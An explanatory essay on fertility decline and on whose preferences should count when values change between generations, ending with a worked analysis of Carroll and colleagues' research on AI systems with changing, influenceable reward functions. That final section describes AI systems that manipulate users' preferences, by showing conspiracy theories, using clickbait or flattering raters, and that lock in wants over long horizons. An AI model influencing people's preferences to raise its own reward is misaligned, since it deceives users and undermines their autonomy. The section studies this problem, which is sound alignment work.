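The selection argument holds only if daughters from large families have more children than other women. In *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, Vogl (2020) tested this with surveys from 40 developing countries, comparing how many siblings each woman had with how many children she had borne by age 25.

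In Bolivia, women born between 1945 and 1954 had about the same number of children however many siblings they had, but women born between 1975 and 1983 had, on average, 0.08 more children for each additional sibling. In some older African generations, women from the largest families had fewer children than women from small ones.

Vogl attributes this to schooling. Before births began to fall, better-off parents could afford more children and also sent more of them to school. The schooled daughters were among the first to have small families, so the link between mothers' and daughters' family sizes weakened or reversed as the decline began. A generation later, educated mothers had few children and educated their daughters, who also had few, so the link grew stronger. In Bolivia, this change in who received schooling explains more than half of the increase.

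A stronger link raises average fertility, because large families supply more of the next generation. Vogl shows that the increase is roughly

*b* × *V*/*M*,

where *b* is the number of extra children a woman has for each additional sibling, *M* is the average number of children in the mothers' generation and *V* is the variance, a measure of how much family size differed among those mothers. Suppose half of mothers have two children and half have six. *M* and *V* are both 4, so the ratio is 1. If *b* is 0.1, the daughters have 0.1 more children on average than they would if every family had contributed equally to their generation.

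The real effect is similarly small. Vogl found that in countries where the fertility rate had fallen below three, it was about 4 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. At a rate of 2.5, that is about a tenth of a child per woman. This is evidence that selection operates in ordinary populations, but its effect is much smaller than a decline of three or four children per woman.

Much of the link Vogl found between mothers' and daughters' family sizes runs through schooling, so the results also don't show that daughters inherit their mothers' wishes. A daughter may have many children because she got little education and had little to gain from a small family. If a government gave her own daughters better schools, the link could break again.

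### Forecasts of a rebound

Collins and Page (2018) argued in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* that genes will push fertility back up. Studies of twins and other relatives in modern populations suggest that genetic differences account for 20 to 40 percent of the variation in family size. One American study also found a genetic influence on the number of children people wanted or expected. The genetic influence on family size seems to have been close to zero before birth control became common. Once people can choose how many children to have, inherited differences in personality or fondness for children can affect that choice.

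Collins and Page kept the United Nations' method of forecasting for countries whose births were still falling. For countries that had finished the transition, they replaced its assumption that fertility settles around a long-term average. In their model, average fertility *f* changes every five years by

(*h*²/6) × (*t* − *f*),

where *h*² is the genetic share of the variation, which they set at 0.3, and *t* is the average size of the families that children come from. Dividing by six spreads the change over the six five-year periods in a generation. The average child comes from a larger family than the average woman has, since large families contain more children. Under the statistical distribution that Collins and Page assumed, *t* is always exactly one more than *f*. Fertility therefore rises by 0.05 every five years, or 0.3 per generation, apart from random variation.

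They projected a world fertility rate of 2.21 and a population of 12.4 billion at the end of the century, compared with 1.82 and 11.3 billion under the United Nations' method. For Europe, they projected a fertility rate of 2.46, compared with the UN's 1.83.

The model has no force that pulls fertility down once a country has finished the transition. Arenberg and colleagues object that it therefore implies steadily rising fertility in rich countries, contrary to the record of the previous half century. American fertility has also kept falling since Collins and Page forecast that it would rise. They did concede that new ways of living, such as virtual reality, could delay or offset the rise.

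One figure they cite also makes selection look faster than it is. Danes born in 1968–69 who had at least four siblings were 8.8 percent of their generation but had 15.1 percent of its children by 1994, when they were only about 26. If people from large families tend to have children earlier, that share would fall as the rest of the generation had theirs.

### Why norms have moved faster

In 1981 Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman described falling fertility as a race in which the habit of having small families must spread from person to person faster than large families pass their habits on to their children. So far, the small-family habit has spread much faster. Iran's fertility rate dropped by more than four children per woman in under forty years, whereas selection in Collins and Page's model would add back less than half a child in that time.

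Groups with large families have also been having fewer children. Arenberg and colleagues found that the number of children women had by age 30 was falling in 46 of 48 mostly poor countries, and in all 16 groups of Indian women they compared, divided by region, religion, schooling and urban or rural residence. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20 percent fewer children than those born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019.

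This record does not show what will happen once most people who are open to small families already have them. In a model by Martin Kolk and colleagues, fertility eventually recovers unless new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing. They have kept appearing over the past century, but nobody knows whether they always will. Arenberg and colleagues showed that fertility can also stay low without new lifestyles, if enough children from large families keep adopting the existing small-family life.

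### Changed minds and changed membership

An average can change because people change their minds or because the makeup of the population changes. In the earlier example with 20 percent leaving, the average number of children per woman rises from 2.4 to 2.8 in one generation, although neither group changes its habits. Suppose instead that over the same generation the large-family group goes from six children to four and everyone else goes from two to 1.5. The average then falls to 2.0, even though the large-family group has doubled its share of the population.

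A survey that reported only national averages could miss both changes. If Israel's average ideal family size rose over the next forty years, secular Israelis might have come to want more children, or a larger share of respondents might simply be Haredi. Researchers can tell the difference by following the same people and families over time and recording who leaves each community.

The changes in France, Britain, Brazil and China mostly involved people, or their children, coming to act differently from their parents. In a rebound through selection, there would be fewer descendants of people who had wanted two children, but those descendants would not have gone back to wanting six. By contrast, a Haredi woman who leaves her community at 20 and later wants two children has changed her mind, though in the selection arithmetic she is only a loss to one group and a gain to the other.

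### Hanson's "cultural drift"

The economist Robin Hanson thinks falling fertility is a symptom of a larger problem. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* he writes that it "seems the clearest example of a maladaptive cultural trend", because healthy species don't decline in times of peace and plenty.

Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that people owe their success to copying one another, and that selection used to weed out bad customs. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures, and war, famine or disease soon destroyed those whose customs served them badly. Since then, most have merged into one worldwide elite culture, few cultures die, and activists change norms for reasons unrelated to survival. Businesses still compete, so technology keeps improving, but nothing quickly corrects a bad norm that almost everyone shares. Hanson calls the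 resulting change cultural drift. Selection now works mainly through differences in fertility, which takes centuries.

He expects the world's population and economy to shrink, innovation to stop, and groups like the Amish and Haredim to dominate within a few centuries. He thinks these groups would then build a rich, peaceful culture of their own, which would also drift.

Hanson's argument explains why a harmful norm might last, but he has little evidence of how much selection has weakened. His estimate that corrections now take about 5.5 times as long comes from asking five AI language models. The forecast about the Amish also assumes their growth will continue for a very long time. If they doubled every 20 years, they would take almost three centuries to match today's world population. Their way of life depends on affordable farmland, and Haredi men can study full time partly because other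 Israelis pay most of the taxes. Neither arrangement could survive unchanged if these groups became the majority.

Hanson's forecast about innovation is also disputed. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after an interview with him, quotes the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who thinks scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing but doubts it will come soon enough. Recent progress in AI has made that doubt harder to defend.

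### Adaptive for whom

Even if Hanson's prediction is right, it isn't obvious why the outcome would be a failure. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if the Amish replaced today's liberal culture, selection would be working as it should. The harms Hanson lists, such as less innovation and less liberty, are harms by the standards of the culture that would be disappearing. People who hold those standards have good reason to worry because they value liberty; the theory of cultural evolution only predicts that liberty is at risk.

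Hanson replies that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. This is a good reason for people who care about the far future to avoid dying out, but a steady 2.1 children per woman would be enough for that. The reply also assumes that people pass on their values mainly through descendants. Catholic monks have no children, yet they have passed on their way of life for some fifteen centuries by recruiting other people's. They still need other people to have children, but those people don't have to be monks.

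Evolution also gives no reason to treat reproductive success as the measure of a good life. Natural selection helps explain why people enjoy sex and love their children, but that doesn't mean they want as many descendants as possible. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human values are far more complex than genetic fitness. By the standard of fitness, a Brazilian woman in 1960 who wanted three children and had six did better than a granddaughter who wanted two and had two, but few people would judge their lives that way. A woman today who wants two children and has one has missed something by her own standard, and that would be true even if the population were growing.

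## Whose wants should count when wants change between generations

If Hanson's standard, the number of descendants, does not measure how well a life goes, an obvious alternative is whether people get what they want. This standard is fairly easy to apply to one woman at one time, but much harder to apply over several generations, because the same policy can satisfy a grandmother and disappoint her granddaughter.

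In an invented Brazilian family, Rosa wanted six children and had six. Her granddaughter Clara wants one, has one and is glad of it. Vaccines, schools, office jobs and television spread in the years between, and Rosa's generation wanted many of these changes and helped bring them about. If a government in 1960 had foreseen the effect on family size and could have sped it up or slowed it down, it would have had to decide whether to count Rosa's wants, Clara's or both. An AI system with a long-term objective might face the same kind of decision.

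### Present wants and past ones

One rule is to count only the wants people have at the time of the decision. In 1960 that means Rosa's, and today it means Clara's. The rule works well when the effects come quickly, as with supplying contraceptives this year. But a decision in 1960 about girls' schools would mostly have affected women of Clara's generation, who had not been born and so had no wants to count.

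In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argued for putting present values first, though he was writing about a single person's choices. He reasoned that if a person may ignore a desire because it belongs to someone else, she may also ignore one because she does not have it now. In an example he borrowed from Thomas Nagel, a young man who loves risk and strong emotions predicts that in twenty years he will value security and status. Parfit thought it irrational for the young man to give those future values equal weight if he now considers them worthless. By the same reasoning, Rosa could put her own idea of a good family first, even if she knew that her granddaughter would reject it.

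Parfit also saw that it may be arrogant to assume one's present values are the right ones. But anyone who takes that doubt seriously has a reason to give weight to other people's values as well as her future self's. Officials who act for both Rosa and Clara should feel the doubt more strongly than either woman does.

Past desires raise a different problem. Some desires matter only while they last. A person who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants this only if she still feels like it then. Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagined working and giving money for fifty years to save Venice, then losing interest. If all desires counted equally, whenever a person had them, his fifty-year desire could outweigh everything he wanted in his few remaining years, and he would have to keep giving money. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit had wanted above all to be a poet. He still thought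 poetry worthwhile, but he expected most people to doubt that his old wish gave him a strong reason to write poems now.

Rosa, however, still had her wish when she died. Parfit discussed a theory that a person's life goes better if her desires about it come true, even if she never finds out. On this theory, if someone worked all his life to save Venice and a flood destroyed it after his death, his life would have gone less well than people had thought. Parfit found both this claim and its denial defensible. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, argues that even if a person has no reason to fulfil desires she has stopped caring about, it does not follow that events after a death are irrelevant to the desires of the dead.

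Even if the wants of the dead count, it matters exactly what Rosa wanted. If she wanted six children of her own, she got them, and nothing Clara does can change that. If she wanted six because infants died and the farm needed workers, her wish depended on conditions that have ended. She is like the person who tried to save Venice only if she wanted a long line of large families and worked to bring it about. Surveys of how many children women want for themselves do not record wishes of that kind, so giving weight to past answers would probably do little to settle how many children Clara should have.

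### Pettigrew's weighted average

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange for anyone to decide partly on the basis of what he had wanted ten years earlier. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, disagrees. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for all of them. The value of an option is

*V* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + …,

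where *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on are the values that the different selves place on the result, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are weights that add up to 1.

In one example, Aneri is choosing between conservation work and the police. She values making her own decisions, but she knows that police work would teach her to value conformity. All her selves would rate the conservation job 6. Her past and present selves rate the police job 2, but the future self it would produce would rate it 18. If that future self gets weight *a*, the police job scores higher when 2(1 − *a*) + 18*a* is more than 6, so when *a* is above one quarter.

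Pettigrew thinks rationality puts few limits on how a person weights her different selves. He suggests giving more weight to selves whose memories and values are close to those of the present self, and to past selves who made sacrifices for her. He supports the point about sacrifices with the example of Roshni, a young woman whose grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her, and silently hoped she would go to university. After her grandmother's death, Roshni leans slightly against going. Pettigrew argues that she owes her grandmother's wish some weight, enough to tip the balance toward going. But he thinks she owes this only if her grandmother taught her so that Roshni could choose for herself. If her grandmother did it to get her into university, it was an investment, which creates no such debt.

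Suppose Rosa took in washing to keep her daughter, and later Clara, in school so that they could live as they chose. Then Clara would owe it to Rosa to give her hopes some weight. If Clara were already torn between having one child and two, that might persuade her to have two, but it could hardly persuade her to have six. The schooling she owes to Rosa probably also made her want a smaller family.

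Pettigrew gives another reason that applies to generations. He imagines a group whose members take turns being the only one who can make decisions. He argues that whoever is deciding should take the others' preferences into account. Generations are similar, except that later ones never get a turn at the decisions that shaped them.

Pettigrew's formula gives a surprising result when applied to choices between generations, which he did not design it for. Suppose Rosa rates a future of large families 8 and one of small families 4. Suppose also that her granddaughter will rate her own life 9 in either future, because she will want and have six children if large families persist, and want and have one if small families spread. Since the granddaughter's ratings are equal, Rosa's preference decides the outcome, however little weight it gets. Now suppose that poor health and a lack of schooling lower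 the granddaughter's rating in the large-family future to 7. The small-family future then scores higher only if the granddaughter's ratings get more than two-thirds of the weight.

This calculation assumes that the two women's ratings are on the same scale, which is hard to establish. Setting the weights by closeness of values also favors whoever is deciding, because Rosa and Clara would each discount the other for having different values.

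### Wants that survive information and reflection

It might be fairer to count only what people would want if they knew the facts and thought clearly. If Rosa had known in 1960 that all her children would live and that schooling would soon pay better than farm work, she might have wanted three. If Clara knew more about how hard it can be to conceive at forty, she might want to have a second child soon. Better information would probably bring the two women's wants closer together.

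Full information and clear thinking would not necessarily lead Rosa and Clara to want the same number of children. Rosa could know everything Clara knows and still think that a house full of children is the best thing in life. Parfit gives a general reason to expect such differences to remain. He describes a volunteer who imagines a pain and a pleasure as vividly as he can before learning which would come first. Parfit thinks the volunteer might still accept the pain if the pleasure came at once, but not if it came a year later. If so, some biases remain even when people are fully informed and think clearly.

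Nobody can interview the fully informed Rosa, either, so an official has to guess what she would say and may guess whatever suits the policy. The Bangladeshi officials who told couples that two children were enough could have said that any well-informed couple would agree.

### Sour grapes on both sides

Clear thinking may also fail to correct a wish that people formed because they lacked options. In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes he cannot reach and declares them too green to eat. In *Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016), first published in 1983, the philosopher Jon Elster calls preferences adaptive when people adjust what they want to what they can get. A planner who cares only about satisfying wants would see no loss in keeping the fox away from the grapes. Elster asks why wants should be the standard of justice if a lack of options may have shaped them.

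According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster saw adaptive preferences as an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach, whether or not the person was badly off. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were more concerned about deprivation. A woman who has never had enough food, schooling or say at home may tell an interviewer that she is content, and a government that relied on her answer would do nothing for her. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, treats these as separate objections and describes Elster's as the claim that adaptive preferences are not autonomous.

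Both women may have adapted their wants to their circumstances. Rosa had little schooling, no reliable contraception and neighbors who admired large families, so she may have learned to value the large family she could not easily avoid. Clara has a high rent, an employer who penalizes long absences and a husband who does little at home. She may have decided that she never wanted a second child because having one seemed out of reach. Greeks appear to have lowered their ideal family size in a similar way during their economic crisis.

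One way to test Elster's version is to give people the missing option and see what they do. The Matlab trial offers some evidence about women in Rosa's position. In 1979, women in the comparison area wanted about two fewer children than they were having, so they had not fully adapted to their lack of control over births. China is closer to Clara's case. The rise in second births after the one-child limit ended was mostly temporary, so something else, perhaps cost, was also keeping couples from having a second child.

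This test can show that a want depends on a present obstacle, but it cannot rule out that a past obstacle created the want. A fox who finally gets a ladder and still walks past the grapes may have lost his taste for them during the years when he could not reach them.

Settling Sen and Nussbaum's objection would require different evidence, about whether each woman had health, education, safety and a say in her own life. It would also require a view of which of these matter regardless of what she says she wants. By most such standards Rosa was worse off than Clara, so there is more reason to doubt that Rosa's "six" was good for her.

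That does not mean Rosa's village fooled her. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Serene Khader, describes her argument that aid workers should treat oppressed women as making reasonable choices among few options. If Rosa had no pension, having six children may have been a sensible way to prepare for old age. In that case she would have needed better options rather than better values, and the same could be true of Clara, given her rent.

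### Choosing a child without knowing what it is like

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that even a well-educated woman with plenty of options lacks the information she most needs to decide whether to have a child. IAI's *Choosing the self we want to be* explains that a first child can be transformative in two ways. A person may have to become a parent to know what it is like, just as someone who has never seen color cannot know what red looks like. Becoming a parent can also change a person's deepest preferences, including the ones they would use to judge the choice. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul concludes that it is not rational to choose either to have a child or to stay childless by imagining what having one would be like.

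The argument applies better to Clara than to Rosa. Paul and Healy (2013) note in *What you Can't Expect when you're Expecting* that until fairly recently people had children to get an heir or help around the house, to protect themselves against destitution, or to obey the command to be fruitful. If Rosa wanted support in old age, she needed to know whether children would provide it, not how motherhood would feel. The argument also applies less to Clara's decision about a second child, since she is already a mother.

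The simplest reply is that a childless woman can ask parents. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman 2015) defends relying on what others say, but considers a difficulty. Parents have good reason to be glad that their children exist, and they might be glad even if having them had been a poor decision. This is one reason to be cautious about the American survey in which parents rated life with children much higher than childless people did.

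Pettigrew replies that we can treat future values like any other uncertainty. A woman can list the ways she might come to feel about parenthood, judge how likely each one is, and include them all in the weighted average. Paul objects that a choice based on such odds may not be authentically her own. Pettigrew writes that he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, and has watched friends come to value time with their children above time with friends. His method gives him a way to think about the choice, but he still has to pick the weights.

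### What a single life has that generations lack

When someone's values change during her own life, she has held both the old values and the new. A woman who has left a Haredi community may remember expecting to want seven children. She judges the old wish by her new values, but she knows something of what it was like to hold it. Rosa and Clara lack that knowledge of each other's wishes, because Rosa wanted six children, Clara wanted one, and neither ever wanted what the other did.

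A single person can also accept a loss at 25 for the sake of a gain at 50, because both are hers. If Rosa is disappointed that the family is shrinking, Clara's contentment does not compensate her unless she cares about Clara's happiness for its own sake. Parfit would have seen less contrast here. He thought that shared memories, beliefs and values often matter more than being the same person, and someone's ties to her distant future self can be weak too. But Rosa shares no memories with a great-granddaughter born after her death.

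### Who will exist to be satisfied

A choice that affects family size also affects who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that each person comes from one particular egg and sperm, so even a split-second delay in conception would probably have produced a different person. Parfit used this fact to raise the non-identity problem. A community might use up its natural resources, live slightly better for two centuries and leave later people much worse off. If it had conserved the resources, couples would have met and conceived at different times, and those later people would never have existed. As long as their lives are worth living, the choice was not worse for any of them. The choice still seems wrong, which is hard to explain if an act can be bad only when it is bad for someone.

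The problem applies to Clara too. Without Globo's soap operas, her parents might not have met, and they would almost certainly not have conceived her. So nobody can defend the programs by saying they gave Clara a better life than she would otherwise have had.

The number of people changes as well. Suppose the 100 women in one generation either all have six children or all have one. Half of the children are girls, all of them grow up, and every woman in the next generation has the family she wants. The satisfaction scores in the table are invented.

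| | Large families persist | Small families spread |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the next generation | 300 | 50 |
| Share with the family they want | 100% | 100% |
| Average satisfaction | 6 | 9 |
| Total satisfaction | 1,800 | 450 |

The share of women who get what they want is the same in both futures, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The future with large families has more total satisfaction but a lower average. Its total would still be higher if its average fell to 2, since 300 times 2 is 600. Parfit called the extreme version of this result the repugnant conclusion, in which a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can count as better than a smaller one whose lives go very well. Ranking futures by their average has a different drawback, because a handful of extremely happy people would rank above millions who are slightly less happy.

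Another approach is to count only people who will exist whatever happens. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that we favor "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". In the example, only the first 100 women would count, so the wants of Rosa's generation would decide everything. This approach would also imply that there is nothing wrong with using up the resources in Parfit's example.

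*Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (Parfit, 2017) proposes considering both the total benefit and how much each person benefits. On that view, the small-family future could be better despite its lower total, but only if the size of each woman's benefit matters enough. Any method of counting satisfied wants across generations therefore depends on a view about how many people there should be. Song Jian stated his view when he set a population target for China. A planner who only adds up satisfied wants has adopted the total view, perhaps without meaning to.

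### Approval afterward and how the change came about

Clara's gladness does not count in favor of whatever led her to want one child, because if large families had persisted, Rosa would have had a different granddaughter, one glad of her six children. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) examines arguments from later gladness, and Pettigrew discusses a similar case. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that would very probably give a child conceived now an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. She knows she would love the child she conceived now and be glad she had not waited. But she would be just as glad of the child she would have if she waited, so her later gladness favors neither choice. Harman and Pettigrew agree that she should wait.

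Pettigrew adds that a person can prefer her own life to the alternative without having a good life. He imagines a cafeteria with two menus. With the first, the diner takes a pill that makes her love lemon sorbet, and dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then gets the sorbet. With the second, she takes a pill that makes her hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and gets the ice cream. Only the second menu gives her the dessert she prefers, but she should obviously choose the first. A generation could likewise prefer its own family size to any other and still be unhappy by its own standards.

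L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised a related worry about nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them. A common test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterward, but as Pettigrew explains in a later paper, they may approve only because the nudge changed their values. In such cases, regret is better evidence than approval. If Clara wished for a larger family despite having grown up among small ones, that would count heavily against the change.

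Whether a change in values came about in an acceptable way is a separate question. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that values can change because of outside forces, from within or for no particular reason, and that philosophers have hardly considered what this means for autonomy. In the historical cases, the changes came about in quite different ways. Bradlaugh and Besant argued their case in public, and readers could reject it. Globo's viewers could turn off the television, but nobody had told them that watching might affect how many children they had. Chinese officials fined parents for extra births.

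An acceptable process can lead to a result that earlier generations would have hated. If Clara came to want one child through reading and arguing with friends at school, Rosa's disapproval would not show that anyone had wronged either of them. People can also be content with the result of an unacceptable process. A Chinese woman of Clara's age may want one child because the state kept her mother from having two. Her wish is still a reason not to press her into having a second child now, but it does not excuse what officials did to her mother.

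## An AI system told to satisfy present preferences for decades: a worked example

Engineers face the question of whether to count Rosa's wants or Clara's when they decide what an AI system should maximize. Most training methods treat people's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and compared eight objectives for a system whose users' preferences may change, partly because of what the system does. Their examples mostly involve one person and one assistant, but they note that the same model could describe a society whose norms change.

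### A reward function that can change

Engineers often describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state, such as a certain number of schools and child death rate. The system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns the step a score. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest total score.

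Carroll and colleagues add a variable, *θ* (theta), for whatever affects how a person would score an action, including her tastes, beliefs and moods. Each value of *θ* has its own reward function. An action can change the world, *θ* or both, so the person may score the second step by different standards from the first.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. He now scores seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10, but as a believer he would score seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. No policy is best by both sets of scores, a situation the researchers call normatively ambiguous.

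The paper then applies the same numbers to another story. Diana is tired and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is energetic she will want the nudges. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana, but a formula that uses only the numbers cannot treat the two cases differently.

### Eight ways to score a plan

In the table, Σ means the sum over all steps, *a*ₜ is the action at step *t*, and *R*(*θ*, *a*) is the score that people with wants *θ* give to action *a*. The formulas omit the state of the world for brevity. People have wants *θ*₀ at the start, *θ*ₜ at step *t* and *θ*ₕ after the last step. If the system had done nothing, their wants at step *t* would have been *u*ₜ.

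| Objective | Whose wants count | What the system maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | People's wants at each step, as they occur | Σ *R*(*θ*ₜ, *a*ₜ) |
| Final reward | Their wants at the end, applied to every step | Σ *R*(*θ*ₕ, *a*ₜ) |
| Initial reward | Their wants at the start, applied to every step | Σ *R*(*θ*₀, *a*ₜ) |
| Natural shifts reward | The wants they would have had without the system | Σ *R*(*u*ₜ, *a*ₜ) |
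| Constrained real-time reward | Their wants as they occur, using only plans that leave those wants as they would have been | Σ *R*(*θ*ₜ, *a*ₜ), with *θ*ₜ = *u*ₜ at every step |
| Myopic reward | Their present wants, one step at a time | *R*(*θ*ₜ, *a*ₜ) |
| Privileged reward | One set of wants, *θ*ₚ, that the designer considers correct | Σ *R*(*θ*ₚ, *a*ₜ) |
| ParetoUD | Every set of wants that people could come to have | No single sum (see below) |

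Under ParetoUD, the system considers only plans that are "unambiguously desirable" (UD), meaning that Σ *R*(*θ*, *a*ₜ) is at least as high as it would be under inaction for every *θ*. From these plans, it picks one that no other can improve on for one *θ* without doing worse for another. When outcomes depend on chance, all eight objectives use averages over the possible outcomes.

Some existing systems roughly match these objectives. A recommender system that maximizes clicks over many visits resembles real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Developers usually train chatbots on ratings people give after reading a reply, which resembles final reward, so a reply that wins the rater over by flattery can score well. A system that learns a user's wants once and pursues them through long conversations resembles initial reward. The matches are loose, as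 Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, partly because real systems learn from many people at once.

### What a long horizon does

Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences people's wants if those wants develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. The definition includes unintended effects, like those of Brazil's soap operas. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences people's wants.

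Their theorem concerns real-time reward in a simple setting. There are finitely many states, chance plays no part, and people start with one set of wants. The system can reach a point where a particular action gives them a second set, and they never go back. Let *r*₁ be the highest long-run average score per step that the system can earn without changing their wants, and *r*₂ an average it can earn after changing them. If

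*r*₂ − *r*₁ > *ε*

for some positive number *ε*, then over a sufficiently long horizon every best policy changes their wants. The reason is that the cost of changing them is paid once, while the gain grows with every further step. If the change costs 100 points and then brings in 2 extra points a step, it pays off after 50 steps.

A short horizon does not solve the problem, because some kinds of influence work immediately. Clickbait gets clicks right away but later makes readers trust the site less, so a system that counts only immediate clicks will use it. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to find slower kinds of influence, such as forming habits in users.

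### A village with subsidies and schools

This village is invented and does not come from Carroll and colleagues. An AI system controls the village's budget for three periods of about a generation each. In each period the system can subsidize births (F), build schools (B) or do nothing (N). The villagers start out wanting large families (L) but can come to want small ones (S).

If the system subsidizes births, children grow up among large families and want L as adults in the next period. If it builds schools, they want S. They also want S if it does nothing, because life in the nearby towns would change their wants even without schools. People score the three actions as follows.

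| | Subsidize births (F) | Build schools (B) | Do nothing (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who want large families (L) | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| People who want small families (S) | 1 | 8 | 3 |

The best plan is FFF by L's scores, with a total of 18, and BBB by S's scores, with a total of 24. The village is therefore normatively ambiguous, and the best plan depends on the objective.

| Objective | Best plan | Score |
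|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | FFF | 18 |
| Myopic reward | FFF | 6 in each period |
| Real-time reward | BBB | 19, against 18 for FFF |
| Final reward | BBB | 24 |
| Natural shifts reward | FBB | 22 |
| Constrained real-time reward | BBB | 19 |
| Privileged reward | FFF if L is privileged, BBB if S is | 18 or 24 |
| ParetoUD | BBB, or schools mixed with one or two periods of subsidies | No single score |

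Unlike Song Jian's projections for China, the model allows for a policy to change what the next generation wants. The eight objectives still disagree.

### Lock-in without complaints

Under both initial reward and myopic reward, the system subsidizes births in all three periods. This is lock-in, because the villagers would have come to want small families by the second period if the system had done nothing. Each generation gets the action it likes best, so the villagers would all say they were satisfied if surveyed.

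Asking people again does not help. The myopic system in effect surveys people again every period and always gets the answer "large families", because its last round of subsidies produced people who want them. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about retraining, that once a system has locked in what someone wants, that person may repeat it when asked again.

Serving people's first wants does not always preserve those wants, though. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but will hate the life if his assistant talks him into it. A system that maximizes his initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one. Similarly, if the village's first generation most wanted its children to survive, a system that built clinics would be doing as they asked, and their grandchildren might want two children each. Much of the historical decline in desired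 family size looks more like the clinic case than like FFF.

### Wants as they occur

Under real-time reward, the first generation scores the schools at only 3, and the next two score them at 8 each. The total is 19, just above the 18 for subsidies throughout. If the system looks only two periods, or fifty years, ahead, subsidies win by 12 to 11. A system that made a new two-period plan in every generation would therefore keep subsidizing births forever. Over ten generations it would earn 60 points, while a system that built schools from the start would earn 75.

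By the definition of influence above, the subsidies influence wants but BBB does not, because wants change under BBB just as they would have under inaction. A longer horizon therefore removes influence in the village, as it can with clickbait.

The theorem does not cover this case, because the villagers' wants change even without the system and subsidies can change them back. Suppose instead that people go on wanting large families until the system builds schools, and that the change is then permanent. The best long-run average is 6 without the change and 8 after it, so the theorem applies, and building schools scores higher overall within three periods. If people who want small families scored schools at 6.1 instead of 8, it would take 32 periods. The theorem guarantees that influencing people's wants will eventually score higher, but sets no limit on how long that takes.

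### Wants at the end, and wants nobody had

Final reward also leads to BBB, but it does not count the first generation's opinion. If people who wanted large families scored schools at −50, BBB would still be the best plan under final reward, because by the end everyone wants small families and approves of having built the schools. Under real-time reward, BBB would then total −34. The system would instead either subsidize births throughout or do nothing for one period and then build schools, since both plans earn 18.

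The natural shifts reward produces the oddest plan, FBB. Without the system, people would have wanted large families in the first period and small ones afterward, so the system provides subsidies first and then schools. But the subsidies make the second generation want large families too. That generation wants subsidies but gets schools, which it scores at 3. By people's actual preferences, FBB scores 17, less than either FFF or BBB.

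Constrained real-time reward avoids this mistake by ruling out subsidies in the first two periods, because they would keep people's wants from changing. Of the remaining plans, BBB scores highest.

Under ParetoUD, a plan must do at least as well as inaction by both sets of scores. Three periods of inaction total 6 by L's scores and 9 by S's. FFF totals 3 by S's scores, so it fails.

| Plan | Total by L's scores | Total by S's scores |
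|---|---|---|
| Nothing in all three periods | 6 | 9 |
| Schools in all three | 9 | 24 |
| Subsidies in one, schools in two | 12 | 17 |
| Subsidies in two, schools in one | 15 | 10 |
| Subsidies in all three | 18 | 3 |

The order of the actions doesn't change these totals, but it matters a great deal to the villagers. Under BFB, the first generation wants large families and gets schools, the second wants small families and gets subsidies, and the third wants large families again and gets schools. Judged by what each generation wants at the time, the plan scores 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, while doing nothing would score 8. BFB still counts as unambiguously desirable because the test applies each set of wants to the whole plan, including periods when nobody has those wants.

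Carroll and colleagues worry more that ParetoUD is too cautious, and in several of their examples the only plan that passes is to do nothing. This doesn't happen in the village because everyone prefers schools to doing nothing. If people who wanted small families preferred to be left alone and scored doing nothing at 9, no other plan would pass.

### What depends on the numbers

The results for real-time and final reward depend on comparing one generation's scores with another's. Suppose people who want small families have the same preferences but give scores a tenth lower. BBB then earns 3 + 7.2 + 7.2 = 17.4 under real-time reward, so the system subsidizes births instead. Final reward also switches to FFF if those scores fall by more than a quarter. The other six results would be the same on any scale, though whether ParetoUD allows two periods of subsidies depends on how strongly people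 who want small families prefer schools.

Carroll and colleagues give a more extreme case of this problem. A person scores inaction 5 and influence 0 in one state of mind, and inaction 25 and influence 20 in another. She prefers inaction in both states, but real-time reward favors influencing her, because influence puts her in the state where she scores both options higher.
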